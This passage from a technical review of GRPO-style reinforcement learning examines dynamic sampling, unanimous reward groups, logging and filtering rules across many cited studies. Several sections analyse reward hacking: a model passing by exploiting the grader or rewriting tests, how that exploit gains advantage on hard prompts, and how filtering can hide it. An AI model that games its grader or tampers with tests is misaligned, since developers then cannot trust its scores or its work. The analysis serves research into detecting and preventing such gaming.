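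Other filters change the balance between tiers, and whether they shift training towards hard prompts depends a good deal on the details of the rule. *ReNCE* keeps only groups in which at least half the responses are wrong, and permanently removes prompts with a pass rate above 0.8. In the example, the first rule alone would give a batch of about 76% middling and 24% hard prompts early on, and almost nothing but hard prompts later. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on a model for business use, describes a trainer that favours easier prompts. It drops unanimous groups, then rounds the batch up to a whole number of mini-batches by repeating the surviving prompts with the highest pass rates. With 512 prompts and mini-batches of 64, this would raise the easy tier's early share from 20% to about 29%.

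### What the optimizer does without a filter

Plain GRPO does not replace unanimous groups. In the example, a batch of 512 prompts holds about 228 mixed groups early and 97 later, so the gradient averaged over the batch shrinks. Adam may undo much of this shrinkage, because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. If all gradients halve and stay there, the steps soon return to about their old length. The hard prompts, whose share of the gradient has grown, would then move the model more per step even without a filter.

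That is an inference, though two results make it plausible. Xie, Boluki and colleagues (*Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, 2026) trained a coding model twice, changing only a constant factor on the advantages. The typical gradient was 7.6 times as large in one run as in the other, yet the two learned at the same pace and ended at 66.4% and 65.5% on a coding benchmark. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in forecasting models, Adam rescales a batch's gradient without changing which data sources dominate it. Razin and colleagues made the same point about prompts whose rewards hardly vary. None of these studies varied the number of unanimous groups in a batch and measured how Adam responded.

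The compensation would be imperfect in any case, because weight decay and a cap on the gradient's overall size both interfere with it, as Xie and colleagues note. More seriously, Adam can lengthen a step but can't add information to it. An average over 97 groups has about 2.3 times the random error of an average over 512, and rescaling enlarges the error along with the signal. Training also doesn't seem to need the rescaling. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent, which has no such mechanism, matched or beat Adam in this kind of training.

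Qi and colleagues measured a similar effect one stage earlier. Many PPO implementations divide the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. As the model came close to fitting its training set, the remaining advantages were small, and this division magnified them more and more. Removing the division kept the advantages small and improved results on held-out problems. Training pressure can therefore stay high on unsolved problems even when the trainer discards nothing.

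### Penalties and rewards on hard prompts

A theorem in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) seems to count against the idea that hard prompts drive learning. The paper compares the average advantage of a response before and after dynamic sampling. Filtering divides the average for right responses by $1-p^{G-1}$ and the average for wrong ones by $1-(1-p)^{G-1}$. Both divisors are below 1, so both averages grow in magnitude.

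To prove this, consider a wrong response. Its advantage is zero when the other $G-1$ responses are also wrong, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{G-1}$. The average before filtering includes these zeros. The filter removes them and keeps a fraction $1-(1-p)^{G-1}$ of the wrong responses, so the same total penalty is spread over fewer of them. The same argument applies to right responses, except that their zeros come from all-pass groups, which almost never occur on a hard prompt.

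At a pass rate of 0.1 with groups of eight, the filter multiplies the average penalty for a wrong response by about 1.92 and leaves the average reward for a right one almost unchanged. With groups of 16, it multiplies the penalty by 1.26. The imbalance between penalty and reward grows as the pass rate falls and reverses on easy prompts. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard prompts the model mostly learns to avoid the wrong responses it sampled and makes too little use of the rare right ones.

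The theorem holds, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. Dynamic sampling doesn't change the advantages in the groups it keeps, so the rewards and penalties in each group still add up to zero. The average penalty per wrong response rises only because the filter removes many wrong responses that had no penalty. In the example with groups of eight, right responses make up 10% of all responses but 17.6% of those that survive. The ratio of right to wrong responses rises by a factor of 1.92, which exactly cancels the larger average penalty. A hard prompt that survives the filter therefore pushes the model towards its right responses as strongly as under plain GRPO.

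In the paper's experiments, the researchers doubled the advantage of every correct response in groups where fewer than half the responses were correct, and left the rest of DAPO unchanged. They trained two models on DAPO's maths problems for 200 steps and tested them on seven maths benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 34.6% to 39.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41.5% to 46.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying the advantage by 2.5 helped less than doubling it. These large gains suggest that rare correct answers on hard prompts deserve more weight than DAPO gives them. The experiments can't show that dynamic sampling caused this shortfall in weight, because the researchers never tried the same doubling without it.

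The change also makes training depend more on the grader, because it doubles the credit for any response that passes on a hard prompt, including one that exploits a flaw in the grading.

### One exploit in four groups

What a group teaches about an exploit depends on the responses around it. Take a response that passes by exploiting the grader, and put it in four different groups of 16:

| The other 15 responses | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of the others |
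|---|---|---|
| 15 honest passes | 0 | 0 |
| 15 failures | +3.87 | −0.26 each |
| 7 honest passes and 8 failures | +1.00 | +1.00 for each pass, −1.00 for each failure |
| 15 more exploits | 0 | 0 |

An exploit sampled alongside 15 honest passes gets the same reward as they do, so the group's reward signal neither reinforces nor discourages it.

In the evenly mixed group, the exploit gets exactly the same credit as an honest solution. Whether exploits then gain ground on honest passes depends on how the model's responses relate to each other. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work this out for a simplified form of training that smoothly increases the pass rate $p$, with a grader that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If $q$ is the share of passing responses that are exploits, then

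$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\,\bigl[\text{hack bias} + \text{leakage}\bigr].$$

Hack bias is never negative and grows with $q$, so the reward pushes the model more strongly towards exploits as they make up more of the passes. Leakage measures whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct responses. It can be positive or negative, and if it is negative enough, the share of exploits shrinks.

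The factor in front, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. If the bracket stays the same, the share of exploits changes 25 times more slowly on the nearly saturated prompt. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would reduce this ratio to about five in large groups.) When every response passes, the share stops changing. This partly supports the first safety claim, because the reward no longer favours exploits any further, but saturation also preserves exploits that are already established.

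The group of 16 exploits is the extreme case, because DAPO discards the group and the reward provides no signal for unlearning the exploit. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that a correction using only the prompts, the responses and the grader's scores can't guarantee fewer exploits without also risking correct responses. Dynamic sampling uses only this information, so the same limit applies to it.

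The lone exploit among 15 failures matters most for the second safety claim. If the model never solves a prompt honestly, every group without an exploit is all-fail and provides no learning signal. A single exploit makes the group mixed, and only the exploit is rewarded. If the model tries the exploit in 1% of its responses, about 15% of that prompt's groups are mixed, and the filter keeps only those. At 10%, 81% of the groups survive. The prompt therefore takes up more of the training as the exploit spreads, until nearly every response uses it and most groups are filtered out because all their responses get full reward.

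The rule that all-fail prompts get no pressure thus holds only as long as the model finds no way to fool the grader. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) similarly explains the hacking it observed by saying that the model turned to rewriting the tests when it couldn't get enough reward by solving coding tasks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) seeded a model with exploits and found that an exploit the grader accepted got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones, and that exploits took hold only on the hard prompts.

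One could object that +3.87 overstates the danger because it applies to a single response, not the whole update. By Bay and Yearick's identity, the group in which only the exploit is rewarded moves the model about half as far as a group split evenly between rewarded and unrewarded responses.

This reply depends on the assumption that the average pass and the average failure differ equally in both groups. The difference may well be larger with a lone pass, because averaging eight passes smooths out peculiarities that a single pass keeps. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training models to inspect large images, proves that under GRPO the squared advantages average 1 in every mixed group. If the 16 responses pulled the model in unrelated directions with similar strength, the length of the update would depend only on that average, and a lone pass would move the model as far as an even split does. Real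 responses to one prompt have a lot in common, so a lone pass probably moves the model between half as far and just as far as an even split.

The exploit also dominates the direction of the update, so even at half strength the update mostly makes this response more likely. The exploit's squared advantage is 15, while the squared advantages of the 15 failures sum to only 1. In an even split between successes and failures, each response contributes one sixteenth of the total.

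Such an update is also noisy, because it depends so heavily on one response. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update that rises as the variance of a prompt's rewards falls, other things being equal. Noise from harmless quirks would tend to cancel across many prompts, but the effects of an exploit that works on many prompts, such as tampering with the tests, would add up because each update would push the model in a similar direction.

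### Lucky passes

A model can also pass by guessing, without solving the problem or fooling the grader. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that GRPO gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a rare piece of good reasoning. In a group of 16 with one pass, that pass gets an advantage of +3.87 however the model reached it. Clipping offers little protection because it limits how far a token's probability can move but doesn't change the advantage.

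They split the pass rate into two parts,

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g,$$

where $p_r$ is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning and $p_g$ is the chance of getting it some other way. On a question with four options, a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time. If the model can reason its way to the answer in only 5% of its attempts, its pass rate is about 29%, and roughly five passes in six are guesses.

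Questions with free-form answers are safer, but less safe than they look. In a standard training set of about 7,500 maths problems, Wang and colleagues classified 56% as having answers from a limited range, such as small whole numbers. Always answering "2" would solve 2.7% of the problems. Wang and colleagues also state that picking at random among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%, which can't be right if the best single answer scores 2.7%. The 20.6% makes sense as the share of problems whose answer is one of those ten.

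Guessable problems, whose answers come from a limited range, fall from 69% of problems at the lowest of the set's five difficulty levels to 46% at the highest. But a larger share of the passes on a hard problem will be guesses, and each correct guess gets more credit.

To test whether this matters, the researchers replaced GRPO's advantages with a rule they call SignBalance. Every pass gets the same fixed credit no matter how rare it is, and the penalties are scaled so that the two sides balance. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on the maths problems and tested it on eight benchmarks:

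| Benchmark | GRPO | DAPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (multiple choice) | 29.5% | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| SAT-Math (multiple choice) | 65.6% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| MATH-500 (free answers) | 56.6% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Average of all eight | 34.2% | 36.3% | 36.6% |

SignBalance beats GRPO where guessing is easy and loses to it on MATH-500, as the theory predicts. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. All the SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, so the gap on that test is four answers. DAPO, which still gives extra credit for a rare pass, does nearly as well as SignBalance overall and slightly better on AQuA. A version with fixed credit but no balancing step averaged 35.1%, so most of the gain over GRPO came from the balancing.

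The results on larger models were similar, but the margins were smaller. With 3 billion parameters, SignBalance averaged 43.8% on a harder set of benchmarks, against 42.8% for GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a text collection reached 37.8%, against 36.0% for Search-R1, an earlier system with the same base model and training data. In that setting, a "lucky" pass is a right answer found after pointless searches.

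Lucky passes are a milder problem than exploits because guesses also fail. On a four-option question, a guess fails three times in four, and GRPO penalises it each time. Over many groups, GRPO reinforces guessing only while guesses pass more often than the model's other attempts, so this stops once the model can reason its way to the answer more than a quarter of the time. An exploit that always works keeps a positive advantage in every group where any other response fails.

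## Training logs: how often groups agree

The share of groups in which every response gets the same reward depends on how pass rates are spread across a run's prompts, so it has to be measured. The trainer already has every group's scores, so recording this share takes almost no extra computation. Many published logs report it as a single figure, which shows how much of the sampling produced no learning signal but combines all-pass groups with all-fail ones.

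### Logs that count every tie

In *EP-GRPO*, Yu and colleagues logged a standard GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with groups of eight responses. In 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (58.77%), every response in a group received the same reward. Those steps used more than 46 million tokens. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late.

Judging by the token count, each step may have held one group of eight responses, since the wasted responses would then average about 580 tokens, a plausible length for a MATH solution. If so, the whole run graded about as many groups as 33 of DAPO's batches of 512 groups, and the slow rise may cover only a short stretch of training.

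The rise in the total from 54% to 62% may also hide a bigger change. The total would have risen by the same amount if all-fail groups had fallen from 35% to 10% while all-pass groups rose from 19% to 52%. We can't rule this out because the log doesn't separate the two kinds of group.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AAPO*, plot the same combined share and report that it was close to 100% more often in later steps. They say uniformly good groups are frequent late in training, but their plot doesn't show those groups separately either.

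The most extreme figures come from *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which trained the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 to write database queries. With 16 responses per question, typically only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups in a step were mixed, so at least 92% were unanimous. The trainer drew twelve times as many questions as it needed and still filled only 8% to 67% of each batch.

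The researchers attribute this to the model's consistency. Its 16 attempts at a question contained only 3.4 different queries on average, compared with 6.3 for a smaller Gemma model, which produced more mixed groups. They mention both all-pass and all-fail groups without counting either, but their test results allow a rough guess. Before training, the model failed all 16 attempts on about 23% of the benchmark's development questions. If the training questions were similar, all-pass groups outnumbered all-fail ones by about three to one.

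Some developers use the combined share as a warning sign. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that, with groups of 16, the share stayed below 35% in stable runs. In runs that collapsed, it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. The 50% threshold probably doesn't carry over to other set-ups, because those runs also trained the model to be brief, and Yu and colleagues' run was above 50% from the start.

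### All-fail groups first, all-pass groups later

A high share of ties at the start of training often means that the model can't yet do the task. In a toy experiment, Kaddour (2026), *Target Policy Optimization*, counted all-fail groups separately. A small transformer had to write a sequence of eight tokens, each with two possible values, and earned reward only if all eight were right. At the start, about 90% of groups of 32 were all-fail. Random guessing would give about 88%, since each random sequence has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. The share fell as the model learned.

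Sometimes the all-fail phase doesn't end. Kaddour also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO on graph-colouring puzzles. Its average score stayed near zero for 300 steps, so in most groups all 16 responses must have failed.

A stronger model on easier data soon has the opposite problem, with most groups all-pass. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 MATH problems, sampling eight responses per problem. The all-pass share rose from near zero to over 50% within 50 steps, then levelled off at around 75%. At step 250, about 5% of groups were all-fail and roughly 20% were mixed.

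Fifty steps of 256 prompts cover the data about once, not counting the extra prompts that dynamic sampling drew. Most problems therefore became all-pass after appearing in training only once or twice. This suggests that the model improved generally, whether at mathematics or merely at presenting answers in a form the grader accepts, more than it learned individual problems.

Xu and colleagues estimate that the useful part of the dataset shrank to about 3,000 problems. Excluding all-fail groups as well leaves 2,400. The set of useful problems changes, because a prompt the model has nearly mastered still occasionally produces a group with both passes and failures.

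All-fail groups can remain common during training. In the GRPO run from *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025), they stayed at around 30% even after the first pass through the data.

*DAPO* separately plots the share of all-pass prompts for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition maths. The share rises throughout the run, and the team gives this as its reason for adding dynamic sampling. Bay and Yearick tried to reproduce the curve by taking pass rates from another maths dataset and letting them improve over time. Their formula, with one adjustable parameter, explained 92% of the variation. A generic levelling-off curve with two parameters explained 98%, so the match is only weak evidence for their proposed mechanism.

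The separate counts confirm that many easy prompts drop out of the update. They don't show that hard prompts then dominate it, because that depends on which prompts produce the mixed groups. In Xu and colleagues' run, the remaining 20% could be mostly problems the model has nearly mastered, with one failure in eight, or mostly hard ones, with one pass in eight. Logging the number of passes in each mixed group, which is also available in the trainer, would help distinguish these cases.

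### Estimating the share without a training run

A developer can also estimate the share before training by measuring how often a model solves each prompt. Bay and Yearick did this for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. It includes the results of 64 attempts at each problem by Llama-3.1-8B. They put these solve rates into the formula for unanimous groups, and for smaller groups they also drew responses from the 64 recorded attempts.

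| Group size | Unanimous, by formula | Unanimous, by direct draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 59% |
| 8 | 44% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 30% |
| 32 | 23% | not computed |
| 64 | 17% | not computed |

The two methods agree to within two percentage points, so the formula works well when it uses the full distribution of pass rates instead of an average. However, these percentages describe a model that isn't learning, and they again combine all-pass and all-fail groups. Training should raise the all-pass share and lower the all-fail share.

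Larger groups help less and less. Llama solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none, and Bay and Yearick treat this combined 11.2% as a floor that no group size can get below. That is a little too strict, because some of the "always solved" problems would eventually produce a failure with more attempts. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.99, for example, has a 53% chance of being solved 64 times in a row. In practice, few developers would use groups large enough to find these failures.

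### What developers filter out

Several developers have published rules for keeping unanimous groups out of training. (Whether such filtering improves the final model is a matter for controlled experiments.)

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes filtering at several points. For the first reinforcement learning stage, Zyphra's developers kept 84,604 maths, puzzle and related reasoning prompts with pass rates of at most 0.75, and most had pass rates far below that. Between major stages, they retested the datasets with the current model and removed prompts that had become easy for it, so the minimum difficulty rose as the model improved. Within the stages, they used dynamic sampling with groups of 16.

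One stage used 400 puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty. Each generator started at a level where the model passed about half the time. The generator moved up a level when more than 70% of the responses in a group passed and down a level when all of them failed.

In every stage except the last, ZAYA1's advantage formula divided by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation, which added to the emphasis on hard prompts. A lone pass among 16 responses gets an advantage of +15 under this formula, compared with +3.87 under GRPO, while an even split gives +1 and −1 under both. The larger advantage also applies if the lone pass is an exploit.

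*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on reasoning models from NVIDIA, describes a simpler rule for maths. After each pass through the data, the trainer drops every problem that the model solved every time or never. Each dropped hard problem has a 10% chance of returning, in case the model can now solve it. According to the report, about 90% of training samples then carry a learning signal, and the rule needs far fewer responses than filtering every batch.

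*Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) also avoided dynamic sampling because of the extra computation it requires. It filtered its problems once, just before reinforcement learning, using five attempts per problem.

| Report | When the developers measure pass rates | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, first stage | Before the stage | Keep pass rates up to 0.75 |
| *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, puzzle generators | During training | Harder above 0.7, easier at 0 |
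| *Nemotron-Cascade* | After each pass through the data | Drop 0 and 1; hard problems may return |
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* | Once, from five attempts | Keep above 0 and up to 0.8 |
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, instructions | Once, from five attempts | Keep above 0 and up to 0.4 |

These cut-offs are more similar than they look. With five attempts, the only possible pass rate above 0.8 is 1, so Motif's main rule removes exactly the prompts that pass all five or fail all five, treating easy and hard prompts alike. The rule is equivalent to applying DAPO's filter once with groups of five.

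The stricter rule for instructions favours hard prompts. It keeps prompts with one or two passes out of five, so a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.2 has a 61% chance of being kept, and one with a rate of 0.8 has a 6% chance.

A filter applied once also goes out of date. Xu and colleagues' all-pass share rose from near zero to half in 50 steps, and *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) notes that all-pass prompts accumulate with stronger starting models and longer training. Its trainer adjusts for this by using the recent share of useful groups in the log to set the number of extra prompts for each batch.

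### What the scores leave out

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* says that learning usually plateaued because the prompts were too easy, because they were effectively impossible within the sampling budget, or because flaws in the grader or the data made a shortcut easier than genuine reasoning.

Logging unanimous groups helps with the first two, which appear as too many all-pass or all-fail groups. A shortcut is harder to spot because the mixed groups look like healthy learning while it spreads, and the prompt looks mastered once every response uses it.

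Filtering makes this mistake harder to notice. Nemotron-Cascade's rule would drop such a problem after the current pass through the data, and ZAYA1's developers would remove it as too easy before the next stage. The 75% all-pass share in Xu and colleagues' run therefore measures what the grader accepted. Exploits seem unlikely to explain much of it, since checking a final answer in maths is harder to exploit than running tests on code, but the log alone couldn't rule them out.

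Graders also reject correct answers. In *TinyV* (2025), a rule-based grader marked every response wrong for 50% of prompts early in training. When a language model re-graded the responses, that figure fell to 35%. For the 15% of prompts that made up the difference, the model being trained had produced at least one correct answer that the rule-based grader rejected, often because of its format. A filter that drops all-fail groups would have discarded these prompts as too hard.

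Average reward also doesn't show whether accuracy is improving. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A separate accuracy test can reveal this divergence, provided it doesn't share the training grader's flaw.

ZAYA1's developers added checks on the response text because reward curves don't show what the responses contain. One check measures how well each stretch of a response compresses, since repetitive text compresses unusually well. A response that fails the check gets zero reward, even if the grader accepted its answer. This catches a model that repeats itself for thousands of tokens and then states the right number, but it would miss a short, non-repetitive program that hard-codes the expected test outputs.

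## Experiments: discarding mastered prompts or making them useful again

A developer can discard mastered prompts and sample others, or change the prompt, the advantage or the grader so that mastered prompts produce a learning signal again. Researchers have tried both, mostly by training models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics.

### DAPO's ablation

*DAPO* reports an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method one at a time to see how much each matters. It starts from plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, and each row below adds one change to those above it. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

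| Training recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + penalise excessive length gradually | 41% |
| + average over tokens instead of responses | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brings the largest single gain, 8 of the 20 points. But the team added it last, so the 8 points measure its effect on a recipe that already had four other changes. One of those, the higher clipping limit, keeps the model's responses varied, which produces more mixed groups, so the two changes may well strengthen each other. Dynamic sampling could have gained much less, or more, if the team had added it first. The exam has only 30 problems, so 8 points is about two and a half problems. The table also gives only one figure per recipe, so it doesn't show how much two runs of the same recipe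 would differ.

Dynamic sampling also gives each update more mixed groups to average over. Plain GRPO with a larger batch would get some of that benefit, but the ablation doesn't include that comparison.

The team tested dynamic sampling separately on a baseline setting, where it reached the same performance in fewer steps. This is evidence that it speeds up training, but not that it produces a better final model.

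*Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) changed only the sampling rule and averaged results over three runs with different random seeds. On maths, dynamic sampling raised accuracy from 37.7% to 38.5% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 48.1% to 48.7% for one with 4 billion. The gains on logic puzzles were also about half a point. When a group is unanimous, this version samples the same prompt again, up to a cap, whereas DAPO moves on to other prompts. It therefore changes the mix of prompts less than DAPO does, which, along with the much smaller models, may explain part of the gap between these gains and DAPO's eight points.

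A larger study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, October 2025), developed a recipe called ScaleRL and tested two forms of discarding. One drops unanimous groups from the loss without drawing replacements. The other permanently removes a prompt once the model passes it at least 90% of the time. In direct comparisons, each raised the level at which training flattened out, although the study's general conclusion is that such choices mostly affect how efficiently a run uses compute and do little to change that level.

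The 90% rule discards more easy prompts than DAPO's filter does. At a pass rate of 0.9, about four in five groups of 16 contain both passes and failures, so the rule discards prompts that still produce a learning signal. If the rule improves training, rare failures on easy prompts must contribute less than the prompts that replace them.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives similar evidence. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH 128 times. It answered 4,602 of the questions correctly more than 120 times. Training on only the other 2,898 gave an average of 41.7% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for training on all 7,500 and 40.6% before training. The difference is small, and on AIME 2024 the full set did better, at 27.8% against 26.0%.

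### The cost of refilling, and predicting unanimous groups

*DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling hardly changed total training time, because each step needed more sampling but training took fewer steps. Other measurements, made over a fixed number of steps, were less favourable. In Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, 1,000 steps took 528 GPU hours with GRPO and 905 with DAPO.

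How much extra sampling dynamic sampling needs depends heavily on how well the model suits the data. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with and without dynamic sampling at an equal number of updates. With dynamic sampling, a 1.7-billion-parameter model training on MATH needed 2.45 times as many responses. An 8-billion-parameter model training on DAPO's harder problems needed 5.29 times as many, since at first it solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch. Most of the responses discarded early in that run therefore came from groups in which every response failed, not from mastered prompts. When they stopped the larger model's dynamic-sampling run at about one and a half times GRPO's sampling, it had made 32 updates to GRPO's 1,056, and its accuracy was 35.1% against GRPO's 49.9%.

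Several methods try to avoid this extra computation by predicting which prompts will produce unanimous groups and skipping them before the model generates any responses. GRESO, published in 2025, skips each prompt with a probability based on its history in the current run. Zhao and colleagues' method, DEPO, trains a small separate network to predict from a question's text how the current model will score on it. The network learns from rewards that training already produces, and DEPO doesn't skip any prompts during the first 100 steps.

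Aperture, the method that Ellison and colleagues introduce, makes its predictions before the main run. A short trial run trains the model on 512 prompts. The researchers then sample four responses to every prompt in the dataset from the original model and four from the trial model, and estimate the pass rates $p_0$ and $p_1$. A prompt's score is

$$s = \left[1 - p_1^G - (1-p_1)^G\right]\times\left[(1-p_0)^G - (1-p_1)^G\right],$$

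or zero if the pass rate fell. The left bracket is the chance of a mixed group after the trial run, and the right one is the drop in the chance of an all-fail group. With groups of eight, a prompt that rises from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.41, while one that rises from 0.55 to 0.92 scores 0.001. The main run then samples high-scoring prompts more often, though every prompt keeps some chance of selection.

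The trial run and the scoring add 14.7% to the number of responses. In the maths run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Aperture matched the best accuracy of uniform sampling after 68.5% of training, so it needed fewer responses even with the preparation included.

| Study and model size | Method | Cost relative to GRPO | Accuracy, GRPO → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, 1.7B | Dynamic sampling | 2.45 × responses | 31.1% → 32.9% |
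| Le and colleagues, 1.7B | GRESO | 1.58 × responses | 31.1% → 32.4% |
| Le and colleagues, 8B | Dynamic sampling | 5.29 × responses | 49.9% → 49.6% |
| Le and colleagues, 8B | GRESO | 3.99 × responses | 49.9% → 49.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 1.5B | DAPO | 1.71 × GPU hours | 37.9% → 39.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 1.5B | DEPO | 1.00 × GPU hours | 37.9% → 39.4% |
| Ellison and colleagues, 1.7B | Aperture | 1.15 × responses | 37.7% → 39.5% |

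The studies used different benchmarks, so accuracies are comparable only within a study. DAPO's row also includes the effects of its other changes to GRPO. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues kept those changes and replaced only dynamic sampling with their predictor. This gave 40.3%, compared with 39.8% for DAPO. Prediction seems to provide most of the benefit of refilling with much less compute, but on Le and colleagues' larger model, neither dynamic sampling nor GRESO beat plain GRPO.

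Aperture's sampling also shifts towards harder prompts as training progresses, since it favours prompts that the model used to fail and has just begun to pass. The formula doesn't account for how the model passes, so if the pass rate on a prompt rose from 0.05 to 0.20 because the trial model discovered an exploit, the prompt would get the same high score as if the model had learned to solve it.

### Restarting from a wrong attempt

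Kim and colleagues' main experiment kept the mastered questions and made them harder. They took the 2,147 MATH questions that the model had passed between 121 and 127 times out of 128. For each one, they:

1. took one of the model's rare wrong attempts;
2. cut it off after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length;
3. had the model continue from each of these openings 32 times and measured how often it still reached the right answer;
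4. kept the opening with a pass rate closest to 0.5.

They then trained the model to continue from these openings, a method they call failure-prefix conditioning. The question and the grader stay the same, but the model starts partway through a mistake and earns reward only if it still reaches the correct answer. With a pass rate near 0.5, almost every group of 16 contains both correct and incorrect responses.

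| Training data | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH questions | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 saturated questions, asked normally | 40.7% |
| The same questions, restarted from wrong attempts | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new questions with pass rates near 0.5 | 44.0% |
| Restarted questions plus the 2,898 unsaturated ones | 42.3% |

The runs that scored 40.7% and 44.5% used the same questions, so the comparison is clean. It shows that a question can still be useful after the model has mastered it in its ordinary form. Training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty questions gave practically the same gain. It reached 44.4% with a higher length limit, since those questions need longer responses.

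The 40.7% is lower than one might expect from theory alone. At pass rates between 121/128 and 127/128, between 12% and 59% of groups of 16 are mixed, so the ordinary run had some signal to learn from. It may have failed partly because Kim and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, which weakens the signal from easy prompts more than GRPO does. Ordinary training might have done a little better with GRPO, although Adam's rescaling may have offset much of this difference because every prompt in the run was easy.

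It is harder to explain why adding the unsaturated questions lowered the result from 44.5% to 42.3%. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of these questions became saturated during training and diluted the rest, but they did not test this.

The choice of opening matters little. Targeting pass rates of 0.25 and 0.75 gave 44.2% and 43.9% respectively, and cutting every wrong attempt in half gave 44.3%. This is useful because the careful version took 3.3 billion tokens to find the saturated questions and another 1.9 billion to choose the openings. Kim and colleagues estimate that stopping the search for a failure as soon as one appears, and testing fewer openings, would cut the total to about 0.75 billion.

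The new signal also runs out. Training on the same openings brought no further gain after 600 steps, but collecting fresh wrong attempts from the improved model and repeating the procedure raised the average to 45.0%.

In further tests, the researchers gave several models the first 30% of a wrong solution to a benchmark problem. The starting model's accuracy fell by 12.0 points and that of the model trained on medium-difficulty questions fell by 16.9, but the restarted model's fell by only 6.5. When given the first 30% of a *correct* solution, the starting model gained 20.0 points and the restarted model only 12.1. The training apparently made the model less likely to follow the opening it was given, whether right or wrong. On these benchmarks the benefit outweighed the loss, but the evidence covers one small model and one subject.

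Failure-prefix conditioning relies on the grader to decide which attempts are wrong, so the signal it restores reinforces whatever the grader accepts. Suppose a model nearly always passes a coding prompt by using an exploit, and its rare failures are honest attempts. The method would then start the model partway through an honest attempt and reward it for switching to the exploit.

### Rewarding all-pass groups directly

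Le and colleagues left the prompts alone and changed the advantage. Their method, RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts), treats mixed groups exactly as GRPO does. In an all-pass group, it gives every token a positive advantage, and in an all-fail group, a negative or zero one:

$$A_t = \alpha H_t \ \text{(all pass)}, \qquad A_t = -\alpha\,(H_{\max} - H_t) \ \text{(all fail)}.$$

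$H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$, which measures the model's uncertainty when choosing that token, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the response. $\alpha$ is 0.1. If one token had nearly all the probability, the entropy is near zero, and so is the advantage in an all-pass group. If eight tokens were equally likely, the entropy is about 2.1 and the advantage about +0.21. The idea is that high-uncertainty tokens are often turning points in an argument, so they should be rewarded instead of routine phrases.

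RL-ZVP beat GRPO by 2.8 points on average over six maths benchmarks with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 5.2 points with the 8-billion-parameter one, using the same number of responses. On a different training set, the gains were 1.6 and 3.2 points. These totals combine the effects of all-pass and all-fail groups, and the larger model began with almost nothing but failures. Only an ablation on the smaller model separates the two:

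| Version | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.9% |
| No signal from all-fail groups | 47.8% |
| No signal from all-pass groups | 47.3% |
| Fixed +1 or −1 instead of entropy | 46.9% |
| GRPO | 46.8% |

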